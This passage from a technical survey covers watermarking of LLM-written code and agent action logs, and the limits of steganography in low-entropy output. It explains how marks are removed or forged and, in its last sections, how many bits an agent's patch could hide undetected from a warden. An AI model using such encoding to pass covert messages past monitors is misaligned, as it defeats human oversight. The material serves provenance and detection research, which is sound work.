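| 4 | 92.0% (2.4) | 95.2% (2.9) | 97.4% (3.3) |
| 6 | 84.0% (2.2) | 85.4% (2.4) | 98.7% (5.4) |
| 8 | 78.4% (2.0) | 82.0% (2.6) | 91.2% (4.6) |

By this measure, SrcMarker and RoSeMary do no better with longer messages than with four-bit ones. Each message length had a separately trained model, which may explain why RoCoMark did better at six bits than at four.

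A project can carry a longer identifier if each function holds part of it. Yang and colleagues accepted a project's watermark if the number of matching bits had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. With four bits per function, a project needs at least two functions to meet that standard, and if it has only two, all eight bits must be correct.

### Tracing several parties

A company may want to know both which organisation marked a file and which of its contributors the file came from. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, put both answers into the same set of choices. Their tool finds places where it can apply or reverse a rule, gives each place a state of 1 or 0, and sorts the places into groups. A group reads as 1 if enough of its places have state 1. The group readings, c, identify the contributor. Each organisation also has its own matrix, M, and the tool chooses the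 states, r, so that

M · r ≡ c (mod 2)

Modulo 2, an odd sum counts as 1 and an even sum as 0. For example, suppose a group of three places reads as 1 if at least two have state 1. If organisation A's matrix is (1, 1, 0), the first two states must have an odd sum, which leaves 101 and 011. If organisation B's matrix is (0, 1, 1), the last two must have an odd sum, which leaves 110 and 101. All these patterns carry the same message. The equation identifies which organisation marked the code, except that 101 fits both. Longer messages add more equations, so such overlaps are rarer. In tests with simulated organisations, between 91.8% and 100% of marked files were not wrongly attributed to another organisation.

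The main tests of message recovery used four-bit codewords that each held a two-bit message, enough to distinguish only four contributors. Even so, only 70 programs for HumanEval's 164 problems had enough room for one. Seven-bit codewords, which can distinguish 16 contributors, fitted into 361 of 760 longer programs. When a program has too few usable places, MATRIX embeds a fixed code that identifies the organisation but not the contributor.

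The main designs compare as follows on unedited code:

| Scheme | Languages | Message | Recovery | Effect on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-spectrum | Python | 24 bits per file | All identifiers | Not measured |
| CLASP | C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | 4 bits per function, up to 32 | 98–99.7% of bits | 99.3–99.9% still pass |
| SrcMarker | C, C++, Java, JavaScript | 4 bits per function | 91–97% of bits in project code | 97.6–98.0% still pass |
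| RoSeMary | Python | 4 bits per function | 98–99% of marks detected | 95.1–97.6% still pass |
| RoCoMark | Python | 4 bits per function | 97.4% of bits | Over 99.7% still pass |
| MATRIX | Python | 2 bits per program in the main test | All messages, where they fit | Pass rate falls by at most 0.14 points |

These pass rates are generally higher than those of token-level schemes because the tools start with working code and make only rule-based changes.

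### More bits than the model's entropy

If a model writes the original `average` function 99% of the time and the other seven versions share the remaining 1% equally, its choice among the eight has an entropy of 0.11 bits. A scheme that preserves the model's distribution can embed no more than that on average, but the rewriting tool embeds 3 bits.

The tool can exceed the entropy because it changes the distribution. If all three-bit messages are equally common, so are all eight versions. Cachin's divergence, the measure of secrecy in the first section, then equals 3 − 0.11, or 2.89 bits. More generally, if a tool uses N equivalent versions equally often and the model's entropy over them is H, then

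D(P_c ‖ P_s) = log₂ N − H

Every bit beyond the model's entropy therefore makes the mark easier to notice. Someone who knows the model's habits could flag every version except the usual one, catching 87.5% of marked functions and wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. Being noticed may not matter to a provider that announces its watermark, but it would expose a hidden message.

The tool's advantage is that it works on short files. The spread-spectrum scheme fits its 24 bits into files of about 42 lines. At 0.08 bits of entropy per token, Mazor and colleagues' undetectable watermark would need at least 2,100 lines just to show that a mark is present.

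Readers can spot some marks without a statistical test. RoSeMary renamed a parameter from `word` to `dates` in a function that looks for vowels, and in RoCoMark's tests SrcMarker changed `arr` to `SUPPLEMENT`. Yang and colleagues concluded that making marked code indistinguishable from the original was too ambitious a goal. MATRIX chooses at random among valid solutions, and Nie and colleagues found that the resulting patterns were of little use for telling which of four messages a program carried. That test didn't compare marked code with unmarked code, so it doesn't show that the mark is hard to notice.

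### What formatters and reviewers undo

Many software projects run a formatter, which standardises layout, and a linter, which reports style problems, before they accept a change. These tools threaten some choices much more than others:

| Choice | What is likely to undo it |
|---|---|
| Spacing and blank lines | A formatter |
| Unnecessary brackets around a condition | Some formatters, including Black for Python |
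| Order of imports | An import sorter |
| Unusual naming style, or `== None` for `is None` | A programmer following a linter's report |
| Irrelevant names, or a needlessly complicated loop | A reviewer |
| Order of independent statements, or `a < b` for `b > a` | Often nothing |

CLASP's rules include spacing, blank lines and optional braces, while RoSeMary's include brackets around conditions. The spread-spectrum scheme doesn't use layout, so a formatter doesn't remove its mark. After formatting with Black, 97% to 100% of MATRIX's marks are also still detectable. MATRIX's names are more vulnerable to a reviewer, since it adds underscores and suffixes and turns `factorial` into `Factorial_val`. A tool that put all code into one canonical form could also remove many of the remaining choices.

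### After ordinary edits

In *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) measured how small edits to Python code affect green-list watermarks, rather than marks made by rewriting. Single functions were too short for reliable detection, so they checked three at a time. With code from Llama-7B, an early open model, the detector caught 79% of unedited groups, 57% after five rounds of variable renaming, and 34% after five mixed edits, such as new names and extra print statements. They also tested a variant that uses the same green list throughout. Its designers reported that it was more robust in prose, but its detection rate in code fell from 76% to 14% after the mixed edits.

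Such edits do so much damage partly because functions are short, and some single edits in the study changed more than 20% of the tokens. Renaming one variable can also change the green list after each of its occurrences. *SynMark* (2026) tries to avoid this by choosing its lists from the meaning of the preceding code instead of the exact tokens.

Watermarks added by rewriting code can survive renaming if some of their bits are in the program's structure. Renaming half the variables in Java functions cut SrcMarker's bit accuracy from 97% to 80%, and renaming all of them cut it to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. MATRIX puts one copy of its watermark in names and another in structure, and its detector needs only one of them. The detector found at least 96% of watermarks after random renaming and at least 92% after an automatic refactoring tool had restructured the code.

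Longer files also help. With the same settings, the spread-spectrum identifier survived the renaming of eight variables in 1.6% of the files averaging 42 lines, but in all the files averaging 153 lines.

When another language model rewrites the whole program, much less survives. With four of the five models in the spread-spectrum study, the identifier survived in at most 1.6% of files. The study also proves that no such mark can survive if the rewritten code depends only on what the original program does. But real models work from the original code itself and may keep some of its names and structure.

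RoCoMark exploits this by training on rewritten code. It still recovered 75.3% of bits on average after five recent models rewrote its marked functions. By the formula above, that accuracy guarantees only about 0.8 bits of information from each four-bit message. If errors were independent and decoding unmarked code gave uniformly random bits, a detector would need about 16 rewritten functions to reach an average z of 4.

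## Watermarks in an agent's patches and sequences of actions

In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the green-list method on a coding agent as well as on short functions. They drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Without a watermark, it solved 44% of the tasks.

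The researchers then ran the same tasks once with each of 15 watermark settings and applied the detector to the lines that each patch added. The two most detectable settings had AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.774, but the agent solved only 26% and 16% of the tasks with them. Seven settings kept more than 80% of the original solve rate. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.518 to 0.682, with a mean of 0.612.

If the scores of marked and unmarked patches follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.612 means the average marked patch scores only 0.4 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked patches would then catch about 11% of marked ones. The detector would need to combine about 100 patches from the same agent to reach an average z-score of 4.

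The same method did much better on short functions. With Llama 3.1, one setting reached an AUROC of 0.97 while keeping 84% of the unmarked performance, and with DeepSeek-Coder-33B the best settings reached about 0.8 while keeping 80%. The models and the tasks both differ, so it's unclear which made the patches harder to mark. Each solve rate also comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so a gap of a few tasks could be chance, but a fall from 22 solved tasks to 8 is unlikely to be. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary tools that rewrite code without changing its behaviour remove most of the remaining signal.

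### Marking actions instead of text

An agent may take 30 steps to produce a 20-line patch. A behavioural watermark marks those steps by influencing which actions the agent takes, without changing the wording. A mark in the agent's reasoning would often be impossible to check, because many platforms hide the reasoning. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed only the final actions.

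Most behavioural watermarks work roughly like this:

1. The software lists the available actions and obtains a probability for each. It can ask the model to write the probabilities down, or calculate them from the model's token probabilities.
2. It combines a secret key with something the verifier will also have, such as the step number or the last few actions, to produce random-looking numbers.
3. It uses these numbers to choose an action.
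4. The model fills in the details, such as the arguments of a tool call, and the tool runs.
5. The software logs the action and, in some schemes, the probabilities.
6. A verifier with the key and the log recomputes the numbers. It then either tests whether the actions agree with them more often than chance would allow, or decodes a message.

### Shifted and preserved probabilities

*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated social-media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download a post. In each round, the key and the round number determine which behaviours to favour, at least three of the six. The software multiplies the favoured behaviours' probabilities by at least 1.5, then rescales all six probabilities to sum to 1. The verifier counts how often the agent chose a favoured behaviour and computes a z-score, as in the green-list method.

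Over 50 rounds, marked agents with six different personalities had average z-scores of 4.2 to 4.7. No unmarked run exceeded 1.41, and the threshold was 2. With half the behaviours favoured, a z of 4.53 means the agent chose a favoured one 41 times instead of the expected 25. Multiplying the favoured behaviours' probabilities by 1.5 would raise their share from 50% to only 60%, for an average z of 1.4, so the actual bias must have been much stronger. All this evidence is only about whether the mark is present.

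Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, leave the probabilities unchanged and embed an identifier of several bits. In their example, an agent is helping a user to buy a ticket, and the model gives these probabilities: search 40%, book 25%, pay 15%, check in 12% and modify 8%. The software draws them as a bar chart and cuts it horizontally at the top of each bar. Each slice then covers a group of actions equally:

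| Group | Chance of using it | Average bits carried |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 15% | 0 |
| Search, book | 20% | 1 |
| Search, book, pay | 9% | 1.5 |
| Search, book, pay, check in | 16% | 2 |
| All five | 40% | 2.25 |

The key determines the group, and the message the action within it. Suppose the key selects the group of five and the next two message bits are 01. The software uses the key to scramble these bits into 10, which in this example stands for checking in. The verifier sees the check-in in the log, recomputes the group and the scrambling, and recovers 01.

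This procedure preserves each action's probability. For example, checking in belongs to the last two groups, so its total probability is a quarter of 16% plus a fifth of 40%, which is the original 12%. The step has 2.10 bits of entropy but carries 1.56 bits on average. The rest goes into the key's choice of group, which gives the verifier no information.

AgentMark encodes the identifier so that it can be recovered even if the log loses steps. Each embedded bit records whether a keyed selection of the identifier's bits has an odd or an even sum. The verifier treats these bits as equations and can solve for the identifier from any surviving steps that supply enough independent equations. Extra equations guard against false matches. In a simulation, 0.4% of unmarked logs passed verification with 8 extra equations, and none of 1,000 passed with 14 or more.

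Huang and colleagues compared AgentMark with Agent Guide's kind of bias on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and ToolBench, where agents answer requests by calling web services. They used the model DeepSeek-Chat:

| | ALFWorld, standard tasks | ALFWorld, shifted tasks | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, unmarked | 89.5% | 96.8% | 59.9% |
| Success, biased choices | 78.8% | 94.5% | 58.5% |
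| Success, AgentMark | 89.3% | 97.5% | 59.7% |
| AgentMark's bits per step | 1.19 | 1.34 | 0.49 |
| AgentMark's bits per task | 25.5 | 28.4 | 4.93 |

On the standard ALFWorld tasks, the bias also lengthened successful runs from 19.7 steps to 26.1. A poor choice early in a long task can take several more steps to repair, so small shifts in probability add up.

ALFWorld has more room for a watermark because much of the work is searching. An agent that needs an apple can reasonably try the fridge or the side table first, while a ToolBench request often has one obvious next call. At 4.93 bits per task, an 8-bit identifier with 8 spare equations needs the logs of more than three tasks. Capacity also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, each ToolBench step carried more, 0.78 bits, but successful runs averaged under three steps, so a task carried only 2.1 bits.

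AgentMark preserves the list of probabilities that the model writes when asked, which may not match how it would otherwise have acted. Asking for the list did no visible harm, since agents that chose actions without it succeeded slightly less often. The verifier needs the same list and the same record of what the agent saw. When another model reworded that record without changing its meaning, the decoded bits matched at only 17% of marked steps.

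### Missing steps and forged logs

If the key depends on the round number, as in Agent Guide, one missing log entry makes the verifier use the wrong key for every later step. SeqWM, a scheme by An and colleagues, instead uses the key and the previous three actions to draw eight small sets of favoured actions. Being in all eight sets multiplies an action's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to an action in none. The verifier checks each run of four consecutive actions in the log to see whether the fourth is among those favoured after the first three. A missing entry spoils at most four of these checks, and the rest still count.

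An agent's successive actions depend on one another, so the usual formula for z would produce too many false positives. SeqWM's verifier therefore scores the same log with 1,000 random keys and checks whether the real key does better than nearly all of them. This keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level even if the agent repeats itself.

In nine tests with small open models, SeqWM's z-scores ranged from 2.5 to 11.4. The lowest came from a simulated social network with short runs and few possible actions. On ToolBench, each run had at most six steps, so scores of 5 to 9 must combine many runs. Agent Guide never exceeded 1.83, far below the scores in its own paper. AgentMark did no better, but it isn't designed for a yes-or-no test. SeqWM's developers ran this comparison, just as the winning method's developers ran the one for code watermarks.

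Another weakness of a key that depends only on recent actions is that the same situations come up in many runs, and the mark favours the same actions each time. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether someone who sees enough logs could learn these preferences and forge a run. Their simulated attacker studied 200 marked logs and then edited 50 unmarked ones. The verifier accepted 17 of the forgeries with an AgentMark-style key, which used the step number and recent actions, and 9 with a SeqWM-style key, which used only the preceding actions.

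The paper's own scheme, AgentAnchor, adds a new public session number to the key for every run, so preferences an attacker learned from old sessions are useless in a new one. Only one of the 50 forgeries passed, and the verifier attributed none to the owner. The protection depends on never reusing a session number. When the attacker had already seen logs from the same sessions, 44 of the 50 forgeries passed.

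AgentAnchor also sorts what the agent sees into four broad categories of meaning and uses the last three categories in the key, so moderate rewording usually leaves the key unchanged. At each usable step, the key divides the available actions into two sets. The software favours one set to write a 1 and the other to write a 0, and each bit it writes is the parity of some of the bits in the owner's 8-bit identifier. A loose cap limits how far the probabilities can move. If the two sets are equally likely, the favoured one rises from 50% to about 91%.

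Rahaman and colleagues describe TRACE, another 2026 scheme, as combining two marks. The first is in the choice of actions and takes its key from the log's content, so it survives deletions. The second is in counts based on the log's structure and survives rewriting. A single key could hardly handle both kinds of edit, because deletions change positions and rewriting changes content.

### How a coding agent reads files

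Zeng and colleagues designed TrajMark for coding agents. It uses pairs of actions that are close substitutes, such as reading a whole file or only a region of it, with similar pairs for searching and for exploring directories. The key selects about 30% of file names. When the agent first looks at a selected file, the software picks one action from the pair. This choice encodes the parity of some bits of a six-bit owner identifier and adds no extra steps.

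The verifier needs at least ten selected file names. With exactly ten, all must match the claimed identifier, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. At a 30% selection rate, getting ten takes about 33 different files on average. A single bug fix may not touch that many, so TrajMark pools runs.

A second part of TrajMark detects tampering. After critical steps, such as edits and test runs, the software inserts an extra read-only action called a seal. The key and the preceding steps determine which of 12 types of seal it inserts, so a changed step usually no longer matches its seal. Further seals cover pairs of segments and the end of the run. A run with four sealed segments gains seven actions. The seals detected between 95.5% and 100% of single tampering edits, depending on the agent and the model. Zeng and colleagues still prefer signed logs where a trusted party can make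 them.

TrajMark replaces an action with its substitute regardless of the probability the model gave each, much as the rewriting tools in the previous section replace a line of code. It can therefore encode a bit even at a step where the model gave one action almost all the probability. However, the substitute may return different information, which can change what the agent does next.

The schemes differ in what they can report and in how much their tests show:

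| Scheme | What the mark carries | Detection in the main tests | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | Yes or no | All 12 marked runs of 50 rounds | Down 1.4 to 10.7 points in AgentMark's tests |
| AgentMark | 0.49 to 1.34 bits per step with DeepSeek-Chat | Identifier decoded from sufficiently long or pooled logs | Within 1 point of unmarked |
| SeqWM | Yes or no | All nine combinations of model and benchmark | Preserved, according to its developers |
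| AgentAnchor | At most 1 bit per step, for an 8-bit identifier | 47 of 50 ALFWorld runs, 17 of 30 shopping runs | No claim that success is unchanged |
| TrajMark | Six-bit identifier per batch | Correct identifier in all 27 batches | 26.9% solved, compared with 26.3% unmarked |

AgentAnchor's figures are for detecting the mark of an owner named in advance. Identifying an unknown owner is harder, and worked for 42 of the 50 ALFWorld runs and 13 of the 30 shopping runs. With five runs pooled, it worked every time.

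### Steps with one sensible action

A forced action, like a forced token, carries no information. If the model gives one action a probability of 100%, AgentMark always draws the group that contains only that action, so the message cannot affect the choice. When the odds between two actions are 99 to 1, a step carries 0.02 bits on average, less than its entropy of 0.08 bits.

In the shopping test, for example, the agent searches for products by typing a query, and there are far too many possible queries to list. AgentAnchor therefore has the model write one query greedily, taking the most likely token each time and ignoring the watermark key. It then treats that query as the only available action, so the step carries none of the watermark, even though the query may have had many possible wordings.

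Partly for this reason, only 58.9% of the logged shopping steps carried a bit, compared with 75.4% in ALFWorld. Of the 17 shopping runs that the verifier couldn't attribute, 12 had too few distinct coded states or independent equations to identify one owner, however well the remaining steps agreed with the key.

A scheme that shifts probabilities can get more evidence from a near-certain step only by making the agent do something it would otherwise rarely do. Suppose a step has two available actions, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. When the bit favors the rare action, AgentAnchor's cap lets that action's probability rise to about 19%. Averaged over both bit values, the agent would take the rare action in about one such step in ten, ten times as often as before. If the rare action is submitting an unfinished patch, that is a lot of harm for one bit. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that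 their cap on each step doesn't limit effects that build up over a run.

Suppose a 30-step bug fix has six steps that offer two equally good actions and 24 where the action is forced. Suppose also that a watermarking scheme that shifts probabilities leads the agent to take the favoured action 90% of the time at the free steps, and that half of the forced actions happen to be favoured. The run would then have an average of 17.4 favoured actions, 5.4 from the free steps and 12 from the forced ones. That is only 2.4 more than the 15 expected by chance, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.7.

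| How the verifier uses the log | Evidence from one run | Runs needed for the equivalent of z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts favoured actions at all 30 steps | z of 0.9 | 21 |
| Counts them only at the six free steps | z of 2.0 | 5 |
| Decodes one bit from each free step | 6 bits | 3 |

The first two rows use the same arithmetic as forced tokens in a green-list watermark. In the last row, the probabilities stay at 50% and the verifier checks the bits against an identifier it already suspects. An unmarked run has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six bits. A z-score of 4 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 32,000, or 15 bits, so reaching it takes three runs. If the verifier has to discover an unknown 8-bit identifier, it needs about 23 bits, which takes a fourth run.

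This example has 0.2 bits per step, less than half of AgentMark's rate on ToolBench. At the ToolBench rate, a 30-step run would carry almost 15 bits. Huang and colleagues did not test software projects, so the rate for a real coding agent is unknown. It probably varies within a run, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar project has many files it could sensibly open next, while one that has just made an edit will usually run the tests.

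### Marks in copied agent software

An agent product includes a harness, which is the system prompt and tool code around the model. The harness can leak, and a competitor could have a language model rewrite it and sell the result. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for marks that would survive such rewriting. In their tests, a language model repeatedly rewrites the harness without being told about any mark, and the software keeps versions that score well on a set of tasks.

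Their own mark is in a table that tells an ALFWorld agent where to look for each of 61 kinds of object. The secret key decides the order of places that are about equally likely, for example the side table, the fridge and the dining table for an apple. Three places have six possible orders, so this entry can hold up to 2.6 bits. The agent searches in the table's order, so a customer who watches it play at least 40 games can test for the mark without seeing any code.

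The table raises the success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%, so a copier who deletes it gets a lower success rate. The order of the near-ties makes no measurable difference. On new games, Li and colleagues detected the mark in 62 of 76 copies in which the model had rewritten the file containing the table. The result depended heavily on the model and the rewriting software. With one program, the mark survived in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 but in none of the six rewritten by gpt-oss-120b, which tended to abbreviate the table.

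AgentMark's released code survived in only 5 of 12 copies, mainly because the rewriting program stored the code's two files as a single file that would not load. When Li and colleagues moved the code into the tool file, it survived in 9 of 12. Green-list text in the prompt survived in none of the 12 because the program replaced the entire prompt.

These tests cover copiers who don't know about the mark. A copier who knows the scheme can shuffle the near-ties with no measurable loss, and one who asks for more general code removes the mark in 75% to 100% of rewrites. Because the order doesn't affect the task, a copier can change it as freely as the owner can.

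### If only the patch is published

Even the owner of the key cannot read a behavioural watermark from a finished patch. Many different sequences of searches, reads and test runs can end in the same 20 lines, and the patch does not record which sequence the agent used.

A verifier needs the key and the log of actions to check the mark. AgentMark and AgentAnchor also require the probabilities at each step, which an outsider would not normally have. In practice, only the company that ran the agent and anyone it trusts with both the log and the key can check the mark. The company must trust them a great deal, because in AgentAnchor and TrajMark a key holder can also produce a valid mark for any owner. Checking the harness mark doesn't require the log, but it requires access to the running agent.

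Even a complete log with a valid mark may not show who wrote a particular patch. TrajMark does not tie a run to a specific patch, project version or user, so someone could present a genuine log alongside code that came from elsewhere. A reviewer who receives only the code must rely on marks in the code. In the SWE-bench test, the settings that kept most of the agent's ability made detection of those marks barely better than chance.

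## How much hidden information low-entropy output can carry

A patch with too little entropy for a watermark may still have room for a short hidden message. The receiver usually knows the message is there and can rerun the model to read it, so the message can use almost all of the output's entropy. But that entropy also limits how long the message can be without anyone else noticing it.

### The entropy ceiling

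Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, assumes that the warden, Eve, knows the distributions of ordinary text, P_c, and of text with a message inside, P_s, as well as the whole method except the key. A system is ε-secure if

D(P_c ‖ P_s) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

If Eve never accuses Alice wrongly, a divergence of ε bits means she misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), whatever test she uses. At 0.1 bits, that minimum is about 93%. Divergences add up over independent messages, so if Alice sends 100 of them, the total is 10 bits and Eve's minimum chance of missing the whole series falls to about 1 in 1,000.

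Perfect security also caps the length of the message. Let M be a message of ℓ random bits, K the key and S the output. Then

ℓ = H(M | K) = I(M; S | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S)

The first equality holds because the key contains no information about the message. The second holds because Bob can work out the message from the output and the key, so the output must supply all ℓ bits. An output cannot supply more bits than its entropy, and knowing the key cannot raise that entropy. With perfect security, the output has the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, so both have the same entropy, H(S).

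If Eve can read the prompt, the relevant entropy is that of the output given the prompt. Cachin accounts for outside information that everyone has, such as the local weather, by conditioning both distributions on it, and the same approach works for a visible prompt.

The opposite-signs function shows how a hidden message can reach the entropy limit. Its three possible bodies had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Alice can write the first body if her message begins with 0, the second if it begins with 10 and the third if it begins with 11. Random message bits then produce each body exactly as often as the model would. The function carries one bit half the time and two bits the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits.

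### Turning a message into text

That code works neatly because every probability is a half or a quarter. Arithmetic coding, a method from data compression, handles any probabilities. A compressor uses it to turn predictable text into random-looking bits. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, ran it in the other direction with the language model GPT-2, turning random-looking bits into text. Range coding does the same with whole numbers instead of fractions:

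1. Alice encrypts her message, so that its bits look random, and reads them as a whole number.
2. She marks out a line that covers every number the message could have been, and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
3. She writes the token whose stretch of the line contains her number.
4. She divides that stretch among the candidates for the following token, and continues until the stretch contains only her number.

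Bob runs the same model on the same context, follows Alice's tokens to the same final stretch and reads off the number.

Suppose the message is 1011, or 11 out of the numbers from 0 to 15, and the model always gives token A a probability of 75% and token B 25%:

| Step | Stretch for A | Stretch for B | Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 12 | 12 to 16 | A |
| 2 | 0 to 9 | 9 to 12 | B |
| 3 | 9 to 11.25 | 11.25 to 12 | A |
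| 4 | 9 to 10.69 | 10.69 to 11.25 | B |

After four tokens, 11 is the only whole number left. The number 15 would take two tokens (BB), and 0 would take ten.

A token with probability p shrinks the interval to p times its previous width, so Bob learns −log₂ p bits about the number. On average, this is the entropy, so a message of ℓ bits takes about ℓ/H tokens when the entropy is H bits per token.

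Yan and Murawaki (2026) point out in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* that this simple version does not preserve the probabilities exactly. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit messages, 42,599 fall in the first 65% of the line, which is slightly more than 65% of them. The rounding matters more as the stretch narrows. They also warn that reusing the same message number for successive tokens can leave a pattern.

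They solve this by rotating the number before each token. Alice and Bob use their key to generate the same random offset, a fraction of the current stretch, and Alice moves her number forward by that amount, wrapping round to the start if it passes the end. For example, on a line from 0 to 16, an offset of one half moves 11 forward by 8 to 19, which wraps round to 3. The moved number is equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch, so every token keeps its original probability. Bob later undoes the moves in reverse order.

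Yan and Murawaki hid a random 128-bit message in each of 1,000 texts from GPT-2. The texts carried 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy, so a message took about 22 tokens. Classifiers trained to spot the texts were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its output was far less predictable than code. With the same method, Llama 2 carried 3.57 bits per token. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, tested newer chat models on ordinary user requests and measured only about 0.6 to 1.7 bits of entropy per token in most runs. The share of the entropy that a good scheme can use carries over to code, but the 5.93 bits do not.

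### Bounds that guarantee nothing

Many older schemes failed on forced tokens because they redrew each token until a function of it matched the next bit of the message. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous that has reached the word "Tyrannosaurus". The next word is almost certainly "Rex", so if "Rex" maps to the wrong bit, drawing again will not help.

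Meteor lets the number of hidden bits vary from token to token. Alice masks the next message bits with fresh random bits from the key and uses the result as the random number that selects a token. From the token, Bob can tell which range of numbers the random number fell in. If all the numbers in that range begin with the same binary digits, he recovers those digits and removes the mask. Otherwise he recovers nothing, and Alice tries the same message bits again at the next token.

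A token with a probability above 50% never carries a bit in Meteor, because a stretch that wide contains numbers beginning with 0 and numbers beginning with 1. For less likely tokens, Kaptchuk and colleagues prove that the expected number of recovered bits is at least ½(−log₂ p − 1). Averaged over tokens, this gives Meteor's lower bound. Pang and Bai list it beside the bound for Shimmer, a later scheme that carries information over from one token to the next:

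| Entropy per token, H | Meteor: H/2 − 1/2 | Shimmer: 2H/3 − 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | −0.45 | −0.13 |
| 0.67 bits | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 |
| 5.93 bits | 2.47 | 3.75 |

At an entropy of 0.1 bits per token, both bounds are negative, so neither guarantees that the output can carry any hidden information. Meteor's bound becomes positive only above 1 bit per token, and Shimmer's only above 0.3 bits per token.

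A scheme can carry hidden data even when its guarantee is worthless. In Pang and Bai's test with Llama 3, the entropy was 0.67 bits per token and Meteor's bound was negative, yet Meteor carried 0.36 bits per token. It can carry some data even when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. The likely token carries nothing, but if the rare token has the last 1% of the line, all its numbers begin with six 1s in binary, so it carries 6 bits. Since it appears about once in a hundred tokens, the average is 0.06 bits per token, out of an entropy of 0.08.

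Kaptchuk and colleagues also tried Meteor on a rigid format. They trained a small model on the headers of 530,128 web requests, in which little varies except fields such as dates and addresses. Its output carried far fewer hidden bits per character than the output of a similar model trained on Wikipedia. Encoding times also varied more, because some outputs contained long stretches with almost no choice about what came next.

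### Pooling small amounts of entropy

Meteor wastes the small amount of information in a likely token. When a token with a probability of 99% appears, Bob learns that Alice's number was not in the other 1% of the line. That gives him 0.0145 bits, but Meteor can only use whole bits and starts over at the next token. Range coding keeps the narrowed stretch of the line from one token to the next, so the fractions of a bit add up.

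In Pang and Bai's list decoding, Alice and Bob each keep the same list of up to about a million possible beginnings of the message. Before each token, they use their shared key to draw one token from the model's distribution for every candidate on the list. Alice writes the token drawn for her real message, and both cross out every candidate with a different token. Once half the list or less remains, they replace each remaining candidate with two longer ones, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Bob identifies the real message among the last candidates by an ending agreed in advance.

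A token with a probability of 99% removes about 1% of what remains of the list. After 69 such tokens, about half the list is gone, so the pair can add one more bit to the message.

Two studies measured how much of the entropy each scheme used:

| Scheme | Pools entropy over tokens | GPT-2, about 5.9 bits per token | Llama 3, about 0.7 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | No | 72% | 54% |
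| Discop, improved version | No | 95% | 77% |
| Shimmer | Yes | Not tested | 72% |
| SparSamp | Yes | 97% | 93% |
| Range coding | Yes | 99.98% | Not tested |
| List decoding | Yes | Not tested | 99% |

Discop lets the message choose among shifted copies of the model's distribution. When one token dominates, the copies often all lead to that token. SparSamp rules out candidate messages over several tokens, much as list decoding does. The GPT-2 figures come from Yan and Murawaki and the Llama 3 figures from Pang and Bai, who calculated the shares slightly differently. In both sets, the best pooling scheme came close to the entropy limit. Neither study tested output as predictable as GPU kernels, but the pooling mechanism doesn't require any single token to have much entropy.

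### Forty bits and 128 bits

Suppose an agent's code has 0.1 bits of entropy per token, near the low end of the range that Redko and colleagues measured in GPU kernels. A 400-token patch then has 40 bits of entropy, so a message perfectly hidden in it can average at most 40 bits. That is enough for five characters of ordinary text, or for choosing one of about a trillion entries in a list that the sender and receiver already share.

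A robust, undetectable watermark needs roughly 128 bits of entropy to give one yes-or-no answer, by the rule of thumb from Rinberg and colleagues. At 0.1 bits per token, that takes 1,280 tokens, more than three times the length of the patch. The same holds across the measured range:

| Entropy per token | Longest hidden message in 400 tokens | Tokens for one 128-bit watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 bits | 32 bits | 1,600 |
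| 0.1 bits | 40 bits | 1,280 |
| 0.23 bits | 92 bits | about 560 |

The watermark uses about 128 times as much entropy per bit conveyed. The exact figure depends on the scheme and on how secure it has to be, but the gap is large for three reasons.

Range coding has no redundancy, so editing a single token can corrupt the message. If someone changes the second token in the earlier example from B to A, Bob follows the stretch from 0 to 9, which no longer contains 11, and he divides every later stretch wrongly too. A watermark that has to survive such a change must repeat its evidence in many places. A message hidden in code that a reviewer will edit needs similar repetition, so the 40 bits apply only if the patch reaches the receiver unchanged.

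Keeping false positives rare also takes entropy. In Cachin's model, Bob already knows whether Alice is sending a message, but a watermark detector has to determine whether a mark is present. Under the limit on miss rates in the third section, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of entropy, one in a million takes 20, and the one in 2^128 that cryptographers prefer takes 128. In principle, a patch with 40 bits of entropy could hold a yes-or-no mark with a modest false positive rate, provided that nobody edited the patch and the detector had the model and the prompt.

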